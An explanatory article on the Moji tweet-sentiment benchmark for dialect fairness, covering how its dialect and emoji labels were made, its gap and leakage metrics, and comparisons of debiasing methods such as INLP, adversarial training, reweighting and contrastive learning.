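# The Moji sentiment benchmark in fairness research and the fairlib library

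## How the benchmark was built and what it measures

Moji is a collection of English-language tweets that researchers use to test whether a text classifier works equally well on two dialects. Each tweet has a sentiment label, happy or sad, which the classifier has to predict. It also has a dialect label, which records whether a statistical model judged the tweet close to African American English (AAE) or to Standard American English (SAE). Dialect is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not affect how well the classifier works. Researchers train the classifier on data in which most AAE-like tweets are happy and most SAE-like tweets are sad, so it can use dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment. They then check whether a debiasing method, which changes the data, the training or the model, stops the classifier from relying on dialect.

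Elazar and Goldberg (2018) introduced the task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They had in mind software that rates credit, sets insurance premiums or helps with hiring, but knew of no public dataset for such decisions that combined text, outcomes and the writers' demographics, so they used tweets instead. They reasoned that sentiment has no inherent connection with race, so a network that picks up race while learning sentiment will probably do so in more sensitive tasks too. Tweets are also plentiful enough for a researcher to choose how strongly the sentiment labels correlate with race.

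### Where the dialect labels come from

The tweets and their dialect scores come from the DIAL corpus, also known as TwitterAAE, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started from an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates fell inside a US Census blockgroup, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

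For each tweet, the researchers looked up the shares of the blockgroup's residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian, then averaged each share over all of a user's tweets. They did not ask users about their race, and they call the averages a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

A probabilistic model then ties words to these shares. It has one word distribution for each of the four demographic categories, over a vocabulary of 191,873 words, and it treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. For tweet $m$ by user $u$:

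$$\theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\pi_u), \quad z_t \sim \theta_m, \quad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the user's census shares, $\theta_m$ the tweet's own mixture, $z_t$ the category that word $t$ comes from, and $\phi$ the word distributions. Only the words and the census shares are known. Blodgett and colleagues estimate the rest by Gibbs sampling: they go through the corpus again and again, each time reassigning every word to a category $k$ with a probability proportional to

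$$\frac{N_{wk}+\beta/V}{N_k+\beta}\times\frac{N_{mk}+\alpha\pi_{uk}}{N_m+\alpha}$$

The first factor is high when the word is typical of category $k$ across the whole corpus. $N_{wk}$ is the number of times the word currently belongs to $k$, $N_k$ is the number of all words in $k$, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. The second factor is high when the tweet's other words already belong to $k$ ($N_{mk}$ out of $N_m$), or when the user's neighbourhoods do. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, so the neighbourhoods count for as much as ten words here, while the tweets they later sampled averaged 9.4 words.

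A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that the model assigns to the African-American category. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), a follow-up on the same corpus, points out that a score can be high either because the tweet uses many words exclusive to that category or because its author tweets from heavily African-American areas. A sentence in standard spelling can therefore score as AAE-like because of its author's location.

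There is good evidence that the model found a dialect. Blogdett and colleagues took 31 spellings that reflect known features of AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". For 30 of them, the probability under the African-American category was at least as high as under the other categories, and for 13 it was at least 100 times as high. Three well-known grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", were roughly 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users with strongly African-American-aligned language as in tweets by users with strongly white-aligned language. These constructions become more common as a tweet's score rises to between 0.7 and 0.8, then less common at higher scores, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

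The "SAE-like" (Standard American English) group is less standard than its name suggests. In practice, the label means something closer to "typical of Twitter users in white neighbourhoods". Of the words most typical of the white-aligned category, 58.2% were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 79.1% for the African-American category.

### From a dialect corpus to a sentiment task

Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets that the model assigned to one of the two groups with more than 80% confidence. They describe this figure as the probability of the author's race, although the scores released with the corpus are shares of words. For AAE-like tweets, the 80% threshold is just above the range of scores in which the three grammatical constructions are most common.

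To label sentiment, they drew up lists of happy and sad emoji and emoticons, such as :) and :(. They labeled each tweet by the symbols in it and discarded tweets with symbols from both lists. They then deleted the emoji, so a classifier has to infer from the remaining words whether they were happy or sad. After removing duplicates and tweets of fewer than three tokens, they had 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, balanced on both labels.

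On this balanced data, a small recurrent network reached 67.4% accuracy when trained to predict sentiment and 83.9% when trained to predict dialect. The dialect shortcut is easier to learn than sentiment, which makes Moji a demanding test for a debiasing method.

Elazar and Goldberg also made unbalanced versions of their datasets, to imitate a collection of CVs in which women are scarce among managers and over-represented elsewhere. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) varied the degree of imbalance. They used 50,000 tweets of each sentiment and 50,000 of each group, and raised the share of AAE-like tweets from 50% to 80% among the happy tweets while lowering it from 50% to 20% among the sad ones.

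They also replaced the classifier, a network trained from scratch, with DeepMoji, an existing network that had learned from about 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 common emoji appeared in a tweet. In the later Moji experiments, DeepMoji stays frozen and turns each tweet into 2,304 numbers, and only a few layers on top of it are trained. DeepMoji's original task is very close to the benchmark's. Its output also contains information about dialect, since Elazar and Goldberg had already recovered the dialect label from it with 84.7% accuracy.

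Later papers adopted the version in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), which sets the skew at 80% for training and uses a balanced test set. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes as 100,000 training, 8,000 development and 8,000 test tweets.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
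| Happy, AAE-like | 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Happy, SAE-like | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sad, AAE-like | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sad, SAE-like | 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

### Gap and leakage

Researchers score a model on Moji for accuracy and for the gap between the groups. Write $\text{TPR}_{y,g}$ for the share of tweets with true sentiment $y$ and dialect $g$ that the model classifies correctly. The gap is the difference between the two dialects within each sentiment class, combined over the $C$ classes (here two) as a root mean square:

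$$\text{GAP}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\left(\text{TPR}_{y,\text{AAE}}-\text{TPR}_{y,\text{SAE}}\right)^2}$$

The gap is measured on a percentage scale, where 0 is best and 100 is worst. Han and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments with the software library fairlib, which reports 100 minus the gap as "fairness".

A classifier that ignores sentiment and labels every AAE-like tweet happy and every SAE-like tweet sad would score 80% on the skewed training set, where 40% of tweets are happy and AAE-like and 40% are sad and SAE-like. On the balanced test set it would score 50%. It would recognise every happy AAE-like tweet and no happy SAE-like tweet, a difference of 100 points, and the sad class would show the same difference in reverse, so the gap would be 100. A coin flip would also score 50% on the test set, but with a gap of 0, so neither accuracy nor the gap is very informative alone.

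A real classifier has to infer the dialect from the text. If it inferred the dialect correctly 83.9% of the time for each of the four kinds of tweet, the same strategy would yield about 70% accuracy on the skewed data and a gap of about 68 points. Small differences in the gap also warrant caution because, with 2,000 test tweets of each kind, the difference within one sentiment class has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

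Leakage concerns what a model encodes, whatever it predicts. After training, the researcher freezes the model, takes its internal representation $h(x)$ of each tweet, and trains a separate classifier $a$, the attacker, to recover the dialect $g$:

$$\text{Leakage}=P\left(a(h(x))=g\right)$$

An attacker that guesses at random scores 50% when the two dialect groups are balanced. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data even when the sentiment model had learned from skewed data. On skewed data, an attacker could score well by inferring dialect from sentiment alone, so a high score would not show that the model had encoded dialect. In 2021, Han and colleagues measured leakage at the model's last hidden layer and at its output. For their standard model, trained without debiasing, attackers scored 85.6% on the hidden layer and 70.1% on the output. The same model's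 true positive rates differed between the dialect groups by 31.8 points in one sentiment class and 48.4 in the other, which gives a gap of about 41 when combined as a root mean square.

### The skew experiment and the price of debiasing

Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) at different levels of correlation between sentiment and the protected attribute. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the hidden-layer vectors of a trained network. With two groups, this classifier amounts to a single direction $w$ in the vector space. Multiplying every vector by $P=I-ww^\top$ (for $w$ of length 1) removes its component along $w$, so that classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. Other directions usually still predict the attribute to some degree, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction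 too, and repeats. The final step retrains the network's last layer to predict sentiment from the resulting vectors.

In the sentiment experiment, each round of INLP used only tweets from one randomly chosen sentiment class. This matters on skewed data, where a direction that separates happy from sad also predicts dialect fairly well, and INLP might otherwise remove sentiment along with dialect. INLP's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. When the same researchers removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

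Ravfogel and colleagues reported these results, here as percentages:

| AAE-like share of happy tweets | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, INLP | Gap, standard | Gap, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 75 | 19 | 16 |
| 60% | 78 | 74 | 29 | 22 |
| 70% | 81 | 66 | 38 | 24 |
| 80% | 84 | 67 | 45 | 15 |

As skew increases, the standard model becomes less fair and, apparently, more accurate. INLP narrows the fairness gap at every setting, but at 80% skew it lowers accuracy by 17 points. In experiments by Han and colleagues two years later, all eight debiasing methods, including INLP, achieved higher accuracy than the standard model.

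The test data probably explains this. Ravfogel and colleagues do not give the composition of their test set, either with the experiment or in the appendix on the trade-off between accuracy and gap. If it had the same skew as the training set, using dialect would have made the standard model more accurate, and a debiasing method would have lost that gain. On a balanced test set, the dialect shortcut is wrong as often as it is right, so a model that stops using it can become more accurate.

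A calculation supports this reading. Changing the test set from balanced to 40/10/10/40 raises the weight of each of the two favoured cells from 25% to 40% and lowers that of each of the others from 25% to 10%. A model that relies on the shortcut in both classes therefore gains 0.15 times the sum of its two class differences. Han and colleagues' standard model scored 71.6% on balanced data in 2021. On skewed test data it would have gained 12 points and reached 83.6%, almost exactly the 84% in the table.

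The test set explains only part of the loss. If both sentiment classes had the gap shown in the table, the same correction would change the fall from 84% to 67% into a fall from about 70% to about 62%, which is still a real loss. INLP also lowered accuracy on the balanced test set of 2021, from 71.6% to 68.5%, but raised it in 2022, from 72.5% to 73.2%. The number of rounds the researcher runs may explain part of this. Ravfogel and colleagues call their own number somewhat arbitrary, and at 80% skew they found that accuracy hardly fell in the first 180 rounds, while the gap shrank a great deal.

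In the top row of the table, where there is no skew, the standard model still has a gap of 19. Some of this gap may come from DeepMoji. Han and colleagues sorted DeepMoji's 64 emoji into happy and sad and used its predictions without any training on Moji. They found a difference of 18 points between the dialects in one sentiment class and almost none in the other. In 2022 Han and colleagues also saw gaps of roughly 10 to 18 for all methods when the training data had no correlation between dialect and sentiment. Their standard model was fairer when 40% of the happy training tweets were AAE-like than when 50% were, so a balanced training set is not a neutral starting point on this benchmark.

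### How far to trust the labels

The remaining gap could also come from the labels, because an emoji is weak evidence of sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg read their classifier's errors and found many of the tweets ambiguous. For example, "I can't take Amanda seriously" had a happy emoji, but the classifier had called it sad. They did not count such cases or break them down by dialect. The best of the nine models that Han and colleagues compared in 2022 reached only 76.0%, and noisy labels probably account for some of the shortfall. If writers in the two groups use happy emoji ironically at different rates, even a classifier that handles both dialects equally well would show a gap.

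The dialect label raises a different problem, because papers on Moji often treat it as race. Elazar and Goldberg use the two groups as proxies for non-Hispanic blacks and non-Hispanic whites, and Han and colleagues describe the label as the author's ethnicity, as captured in the kind of English used. But the Twitter users never stated their race or ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all speakers of AAE are African American. Their model scores each tweet separately to allow for people who write in more than one way, so the same user can have tweets in both groups. Because Moji groups tweets rather than people, a small gap between its groups is evidence about wording and neighbourhood, and much weaker evidence about how a classifier would treat black and white people.

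The confidence threshold makes Moji even less like ordinary text. The model relies heavily on wording, and the benchmark keeps only the tweets the model is most sure of, so dialect is far easier to detect in Moji than a protected attribute would be in most writing. Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case. A method that fails on Moji might do well on text where the attribute is harder to detect, and the high leakage figures should not be generalized to other datasets.

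The name Moji refers to more than one set of tweets. In 2021, Han and colleagues started from 200,000 tweets, with 50,000 in each combination of dialect and sentiment. A public copy called Moji on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has 1,613,790 training, 179,310 development and 448,276 test tweets. The account that hosts it, LabHC, offers one version with the 80% threshold and another with 90%. The 80% version contains only 44,023 sad AAE-like tweets, fewer than the 50,000 needed to rebuild the 2021 set.

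This copy is also unbalanced in ways the benchmark is not. AAE-like tweets make up 117,036 of its 2,241,376 entries, or about 5%. About 62% of them are happy, compared with 69% of the SAE-like tweets. This correlation between dialect and sentiment is mild and runs in the opposite direction from the one researchers build into the benchmark's training set. Scores from a model trained on the unmodified copy are therefore not comparable with those from the published experiments.

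## Diverse adversaries and balanced training

Two methods that Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested on Moji address the dialect shortcut in different ways. Diverse adversaries change the network so that it holds less of the dialect information that makes the shortcut possible. Balanced training removes the correlation between dialect and sentiment from the data, without changing the network. It is much simpler, and in the first comparison it performed nearly as well as diverse adversaries with about a hundredth of the training time.

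### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, to the sentiment classifier. In the version that Han and colleagues used in 2021, the main model $M$ passes DeepMoji's 2,304 numbers through two trainable layers to produce a hidden vector $h$ of 300 numbers, and a final layer predicts sentiment from $h$. The adversary $A$ receives the same $h$ and predicts dialect. Both networks train on one objective:

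$$\min_M \max_A\; \mathcal{L}(y,\hat y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(g,\hat g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a network gives the true label a low probability. The first term is the loss on sentiment $y$, and the second is the loss on dialect $g$. The adversary affects only the second term, which has a minus sign, so it maximises the expression by predicting dialect well. The main model minimises the same expression, so it has to predict sentiment well while making dialect hard to predict from $h$. The constant $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.8, determines how much the second goal counts.

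Gradient reversal, a technique from Ganin and Lempitsky (2015), makes it possible to train both networks with ordinary gradient descent. A reversal layer sits between $h$ and the adversary. It passes $h$ on unchanged, but when the error signal travels back through it, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. With $\phi$ for the adversary's weights, $\theta$ for the weights of the layers that produce $h$, and $\eta$ for the learning rates, the updates are:

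$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta_A\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_g}{\partial\phi},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_g}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Training updates the adversary to predict dialect better and the layers below it to make those predictions worse. After training, the researchers discard the adversary. The classifier then runs exactly like the standard one and needs no dialect label for new tweets.

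A weakness of adversarial training is that the main model only has to hide information from the adversary it trains against. Elazar and Goldberg concluded in 2018 that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted", because a separately trained classifier may still recover information that the adversary can no longer detect. They tried larger adversaries, more weight on the adversarial loss, and several adversaries at once. These changes could improve the results, but none was best in every case.

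### Making several adversaries differ

With $k$ adversaries, the dialect term becomes the average of their losses. Ideally, each adversary would detect a different trace of dialect, and the main model would have to remove all of these traces. But the adversaries share an architecture, input and optimiser, and differ only in their random starting weights. The objective doesn't reward an adversary for finding a cue the others have missed, so they tend to learn similar representations. Han and colleagues saw little difference between three, five and eight such adversaries.

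Their remedy is a penalty on similarity. Each adversary first turns $h$ into a hidden representation of its own. If $H_i$ is the matrix of these representations for a batch of tweets, with one row per tweet, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\|H_i^\top H_j\right\|_F^2$$

Each entry of $H_i^\top H_j$ is the product of one unit's activity in adversary $i$ and one unit's activity in adversary $j$, summed over the batch. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of these entries. It is zero when every unit in one adversary is orthogonal to every unit in the other, so two adversaries that respond to the same cue in the same tweets incur a large penalty. The penalty also falls when the representations shrink towards zero, which makes the adversaries weaker but not more diverse. The researchers chose a $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ of about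 5,000 by searching on the development data. Much larger values left the adversaries too weak, which lowered accuracy and widened the gaps.

They trained each model ten times with different random seeds and reported these averages, in percent:

| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 |
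| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 |

Han and colleagues do not say which sentiment counts as positive. If it is happy, which is the natural choice, the middle column of gaps covers happy tweets and the last column covers sad tweets.

Most of the improvement comes from the first adversary. The root-mean-square gap across classes falls from 41.0 for the standard model to 22.2 with one adversary. Three ordinary adversaries do no better than one, at 24.0, while three diverse adversaries reduce the gap to 18.5. The difference between three diverse adversaries and one adversary is about three standard errors in each class, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain it. Results with diverse adversaries also vary less between runs, but accuracy differs by only 0.3 points between the two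 methods.

As $\lambda$ increased from 0.01 to about 1, both gaps shrank and accuracy rose for both dialects. Accuracy is expected to rise with fairness on a balanced test set. When $\lambda$ exceeded roughly 16, the model became more biased again. Even at the chosen setting, a linear classifier could recover dialect from the hidden layer almost as well as before.

The objective also works poorly on skewed data. With Moji's 80% skew, an adversary that could recover only the true sentiment from $h$ would still predict dialect with 80% accuracy, and the main model could prevent this only by hiding sentiment, which it needs for its own task. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) explains that ordinary adversarial training pushes $h$ to be independent of dialect overall, whereas the gap depends on differences between dialects among tweets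 of the same sentiment.

They therefore gave the adversary the true sentiment as an extra input. The adversary then gains nothing from finding sentiment in $h$, so the main model can keep it. In this experiment the researchers looked for the fairest model within a 5% loss of accuracy. This more aggressive tuning also gave the older methods much smaller gaps than in 2021. The average gap was 4.8 with the new adversary, compared with 7.1 with an ordinary one. The new adversary also made training far more stable, reducing the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs from 10.1 points to 0.5. Some of that stability may come from the new adversary's larger size, because enlarging the ordinary adversary reduced the standard deviation to 2.3.

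### Correcting the data instead

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Balancing out Bias*, a paper they first posted in 2021, start from the loss that a standard classifier minimises. It is an average over all training tweets, which one can also write as a sum over the four combinations of sentiment and dialect:

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{g}p(y,g)\,\mathcal{L}_{y,g}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{y,g}$ is the average loss for tweets with label $y$ and group $g$, and $p(y,g)$ is their share of the training set. On Moji, happy AAE-like tweets and sad SAE-like tweets each have a share of 0.4, and the other two combinations each have a share of 0.1. The average loss on happy AAE-like tweets so counts four times as much in training as the average loss on happy SAE-like tweets.

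The gap measures a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, under which a classifier should recognise each class equally well in both groups. The corresponding training objective gives the two groups equal weight within each class:

$$\sum_y p(y)\sum_g\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{y,g}$$

To turn the first expression into the second, each tweet needs the weight

$$w_{y,g}=\frac{p(y)}{2\,p(y,g)}$$

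Half of the tweets are happy and half sad, so the weight is $0.5/(2\times0.4)=0.625$ in the two large cells and $0.5/(2\times0.1)=2.5$ in the two small ones. Each cell then counts as 25,000 tweets. Han and colleagues write the weight as $1/p(y,g)$, which gives 2.5 and 10. Both values are four times as large, so the balance between the cells is the same.

Down-sampling reaches the same balance by deleting data. The researchers keep all 10,000 tweets in each small cell and a random 10,000 from each large one, which reduces the training set from 100,000 tweets to 40,000. Reweighting wastes less data, since its effective sample size with Moji's weights is 64,000 tweets by the standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. This probably explains why reweighting was more accurate, at 74.0% against 71.9%. The gaps were similar, at 21.5 and 23.2 respectively.

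Moji cannot show which balancing objective is best, because its sentiment classes and dialect groups are already equal in size. Balancing the dialect groups over the whole dataset therefore changes nothing, and balancing them within each sentiment class gives the same weights as making all four combinations of sentiment and dialect equal.

The objectives do differ on Bios, a set of short biographies used to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, with gender as the protected attribute. Reweighting the genders equally within each occupation gave 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9. Giving every combination of occupation and gender equal weight gave 74.7% accuracy and a gap of 7.4. Down-sampling for the second objective left only about 5,000 biographies, and accuracy fell to 66.1%. The standard model scored 82.3%, so balancing lowered accuracy on Bios, unlike on Moji.

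On Moji, reweighting performed as well as a single adversary, which reached 74.3% accuracy and a gap of 22.2, but slightly worse than diverse adversaries. It trained much faster than either, taking 35 seconds, the same as the standard model. Down-sampling took half as long. One adversary took 36 times as long as the standard model, and three diverse adversaries took 109 times as long, or a little over an hour. Much of this extra time comes from the training schedule, in which an adversary goes through the data 60 times for every pass by the main model. On Bios, where the standard model took 16 minutes, diverse adversaries took only 2.4 times as long, so the factor of 109 is specific to Moji's small classifier.

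### A classifier that takes dialect as an input

Balancing the data also makes it possible to give the classifier the dialect label openly. Han and colleagues reasoned that if people in the two groups express sentiment differently, a model may need group-specific features to treat both well. Their gated model has a shared encoder $E$, which processes every tweet, and one further encoder for each dialect. The dialect label acts as a gate that selects one of these, and the classifier $C$ receives both results:

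$$\hat y=C\big(E(x),\,E_g(x)\big)$$

Trained on the skewed data, this model was the worst in the comparison, with 64.8% accuracy and a gap of 65.2. Bayes' rule shows why. In the training data, an AAE-like tweet is four times as likely to be happy as sad, before the model considers a single word:

$$\frac{P(\text{happy}\mid x,\text{AAE})}{P(\text{sad}\mid x,\text{AAE})}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{happy},\text{AAE})}{P(x\mid\text{sad},\text{AAE})}\times 4$$

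A model that has learned this relationship between dialect and sentiment will call an AAE-like tweet happy unless its words are more than four times as likely in a sad tweet as in a happy one. It is equally biased towards sad for SAE-like tweets. A standard model has to guess the dialect, but the gated model is given the dialect label and can apply this bias to every tweet. Reweighting gives happy and sad tweets equal total weight within each dialect. With reweighting, the gated model reached 74.9% accuracy, the highest in the comparison, and a gap of 13.8.

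The researchers also tried to correct the model after training by mixing the outputs of the two dialect encoders. They call these mixtures soft gates. The weights $\alpha$ for one group and $\beta$ for the other set how much of the mixture comes from the encoder for the opposite dialect. At 0 the model uses only the matching encoder, and at 0.5 it averages the two.

| | Accuracy | Gap | Needs the dialect label at test time |
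|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model | 64.8 | 65.2 | yes |
| Gated, with down-sampling | 72.5 | 16.3 | yes |
| Gated, with reweighting | 74.9 | 13.8 | yes |
| Soft gates, equal mixture | 72.7 | 30.2 | no |
| Soft gates, tuned for accuracy | 74.8 | 20.3 | yes |
| Soft gates, tuned for a small gap | 73.5 | 7.1 | yes |

The gap of 7.1 is the smallest that the researchers report on Moji, and they achieved it with a model trained without balanced data. Its tuned weights are 0.64 and 0.99, so for one dialect it relies almost entirely on the other dialect's encoder, which learned to lean towards the opposite sentiment. The two biases probably cancel out. The researchers tuned the weights on the development set, which is balanced in the same way as the test set, so the method still needs some balanced, labelled tweets. On Bios, where the development and test data differ more, tuning the weights for a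 small gap only reduced it from 11.6, with an equal mixture, to 11.1.

The tuned gates and the gated model with reweighting also need a dialect label for each new tweet, whereas adversarial training, INLP and balanced training use the label only during training. The same words could therefore receive a different sentiment depending on the label. Without labels, the only gated version available is the equal mixture, and its gap is larger than that of plain reweighting.

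### Two figures for the standard model

The 2021 and 2022 papers disagree about how unfair the standard model is. The earlier paper reports a gap for each class, and the later one reports only their root mean square. Combining the earlier figures reproduces the later ones for INLP (33.8), one adversary (22.2) and diverse adversaries (18.5). For the standard model, the same calculation gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{31.8^2+48.4^2}{2}}\approx 41.0$$

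but the 2022 revision of *Balancing out Bias* prints 31.0, next to the same accuracy of 71.6%. A root mean square always lies between the smallest and the largest value that go into it, so 31.0 cannot be the combination of 31.8 and 48.4.

The most obvious explanation is a wrong first digit, but it cannot have been a last-minute typing error, because the paper's combined score for accuracy and gap was calculated from the lower figure. The standard model's score of 0.261 follows from a gap of 31.0, whereas a gap of 41.0 would have given 0.368. Han and colleagues also report a gap of 31.4 for a larger standard model, which suggests that the lower figure may come from a different run or calculation. However, their *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness* experiments found a gap of 38.8 for a standard model on the same data split, with different training settings. On balance, 41.0 is the better figure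 to use.

The choice of baseline determines whether INLP appears to improve fairness. Against a baseline gap of 31.0, INLP makes the classifier less fair as well as less accurate, but against 41.0 it narrows the gap by 7 points. Using 41.0 also raises the measured benefit of reweighting from 9.5 points to 19.5.

### How far balancing goes

Reweighting thus removes nearly half of the standard model's gap without an adversary or any change to the network. The researchers who built the benchmark introduced much of its bias by choosing which tweets to sample, so choosing or weighting the tweets differently can remove much of it.

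Even when all four cells count equally in training, a gap of 21.5 remains, and DeepMoji's own bias and the emoji labels likely contribute to it. To see whether they could offset this gap, Han and colleagues balanced past equality. They gave the large cells a weight of 0.5 and the small ones a weight of 3, so that AAE-like tweets made up 40% of the happy class and 60% of the sad class. The gap fell to 11.3 and accuracy rose slightly, to 74.5%. They singled out 40% because it gave the best test results, so the gap of 11.3 is probably somewhat optimistic, but an improvement of 10 points is too large for that choice alone to explain. The same reweighting did not help the gated model.

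Combining balanced data with the older methods gave mixed results. Reweighting reduced INLP's gap from 33.8 to 15.7. Down-sampling reduced the gap for diverse adversaries from 18.5 to 14.3 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while reweighting did not reduce their gap, which was 18.9. Han and colleagues call balancing and the older methods complementary, which fits the results for three of the four combinations they tried.

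Moji is also unusually easy to balance. Each of its four cells has at least 10,000 training tweets, and every tweet is labelled for the protected attribute. In their 2022 comparison of debiasing methods, Han and colleagues point out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, and that down-sampling leaves no data if one combination is empty. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), an opinion paper, argues that more capable models keep exploiting ever smaller spurious correlations, so even balancing every word in a dataset would not remove them all. Moji's designers knew which correlation they had added and how strong it was, but anyone balancing data collected in the ordinary way must first find out which correlations it contains and how strong they are.

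## Contrastive learning, and whether hiding dialect makes predictions fairer

Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, tested a debiasing method that needs neither an adversary nor reweighted data. They trained the classifier's hidden layer to place tweets with the same sentiment close together, but not tweets with the same dialect. In their comparison on Moji, this reduced both the gap and leakage far more than INLP or diverse adversaries did. Later experiments found methods that reduce either one without the other, so the removal of dialect information may not explain why the gap shrank.

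### How the contrastive method works

A contrastive loss works on pairs of tweets in a training batch. Two tweets form a positive pair if they share a label. With $h_i$ for the hidden vector of tweet $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ for the other tweets in the batch that share its label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_p/\tau)}{\sum_{q\neq i}\exp(h_i\cdot h_q/\tau)}$$

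The product $h_i\cdot h_p$ measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when a tweet moves closer to its positive partners than to the rest of the batch.

Shen and colleagues compute this loss once with sentiment as the label and once with dialect, and subtract the second from the first:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentiment}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialect}})$$

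$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on sentiment. The sentiment contrast pulls happy tweets towards each other and sad tweets towards each other. The dialect contrast has the same form but is subtracted, so it pushes tweets of the same dialect apart.

The two contrasts have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentiment}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialect}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i\left(\bar s_i^{\,\text{dialect}}-\bar s_i^{\,\text{sentiment}}\right)$$

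Here $\bar s_i^{\,\text{dialect}}$ is the average similarity between tweet $i$ and the tweets that share its dialect, and $\bar s_i^{\,\text{sentiment}}$ is the average for the tweets that share its sentiment. Tweets that share both labels appear in both averages, so their contributions largely cancel too. Training therefore pulls together tweets that share only a sentiment and pushes apart tweets that share only a dialect, the opposite of the dialect shortcut's effect.

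On Moji's skewed training set, this is also a form of balancing. For a happy AAE-like tweet, about 80% of each average comes from other happy AAE-like tweets and cancels, leaving a weight of 0.2. For a happy SAE-like tweet, only 20% cancels, leaving 0.8. Happy AAE-like tweets are four times as common as happy SAE-like ones, so the four combinations of sentiment and dialect contribute equally overall.

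The researchers tested a joint version, which trains on all three terms at once, and a two-stage version, which trains the hidden layer on the contrasts alone and then fits a simple classifier on top. The results are averages over ten runs, in percent except for training time:

| | Accuracy | Gap | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 72.1 | 40.2 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 1.0× |
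| INLP | 72.8 | 36.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | – |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 30.6 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 6.5× |
| Contrastive, joint | 75.8 | 13.9 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 1.5× |
| Contrastive, two-stage | 76.0 | 14.4 | 57.0 | 55.4 | 0.2× |

Removing either contrast from the joint version made every measure worse. The large improvement over the standard model is convincing, but the reported lead over diverse adversaries is probably too large, because that method's gap is 30.6 here but 18.5 when calculated from Han and colleagues' own figures.

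The leakage figure of about 55% may also be too low. Shen and colleagues trained their attackers on the skewed training tweets and tested them on the balanced ones. An attacker trained this way learns to predict dialect partly from sentiment, which doesn't help on the test set. Relying on sentiment can lower the attacker's score more when a hidden layer separates happy from sad tweets more clearly.

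### Why it failed on biographies

On Bios, which has 28 professions, the joint version reduced gender leakage from 99.2% to 75.2%, but its gap of 16.8 was almost the same as the standard model's 16.7. The two-stage version reduced the gap to 7.4, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 56.6%.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of classes, since 28 groups of vectors are harder to separate than two. To check this, they trained classifiers only to tell nurses from surgeons. The contrastive method then reduced the gap from 16.7 to 4.9, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Diverse adversaries reduced the gap to 10.4 and INLP to 15.8.

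*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to four, six and eight professions. On accuracy and fairness together, the contrastive method was among the best with two professions and the worst with eight. This fits the explanation, but each added pair of professions also changed the amount of data and its gender balance.

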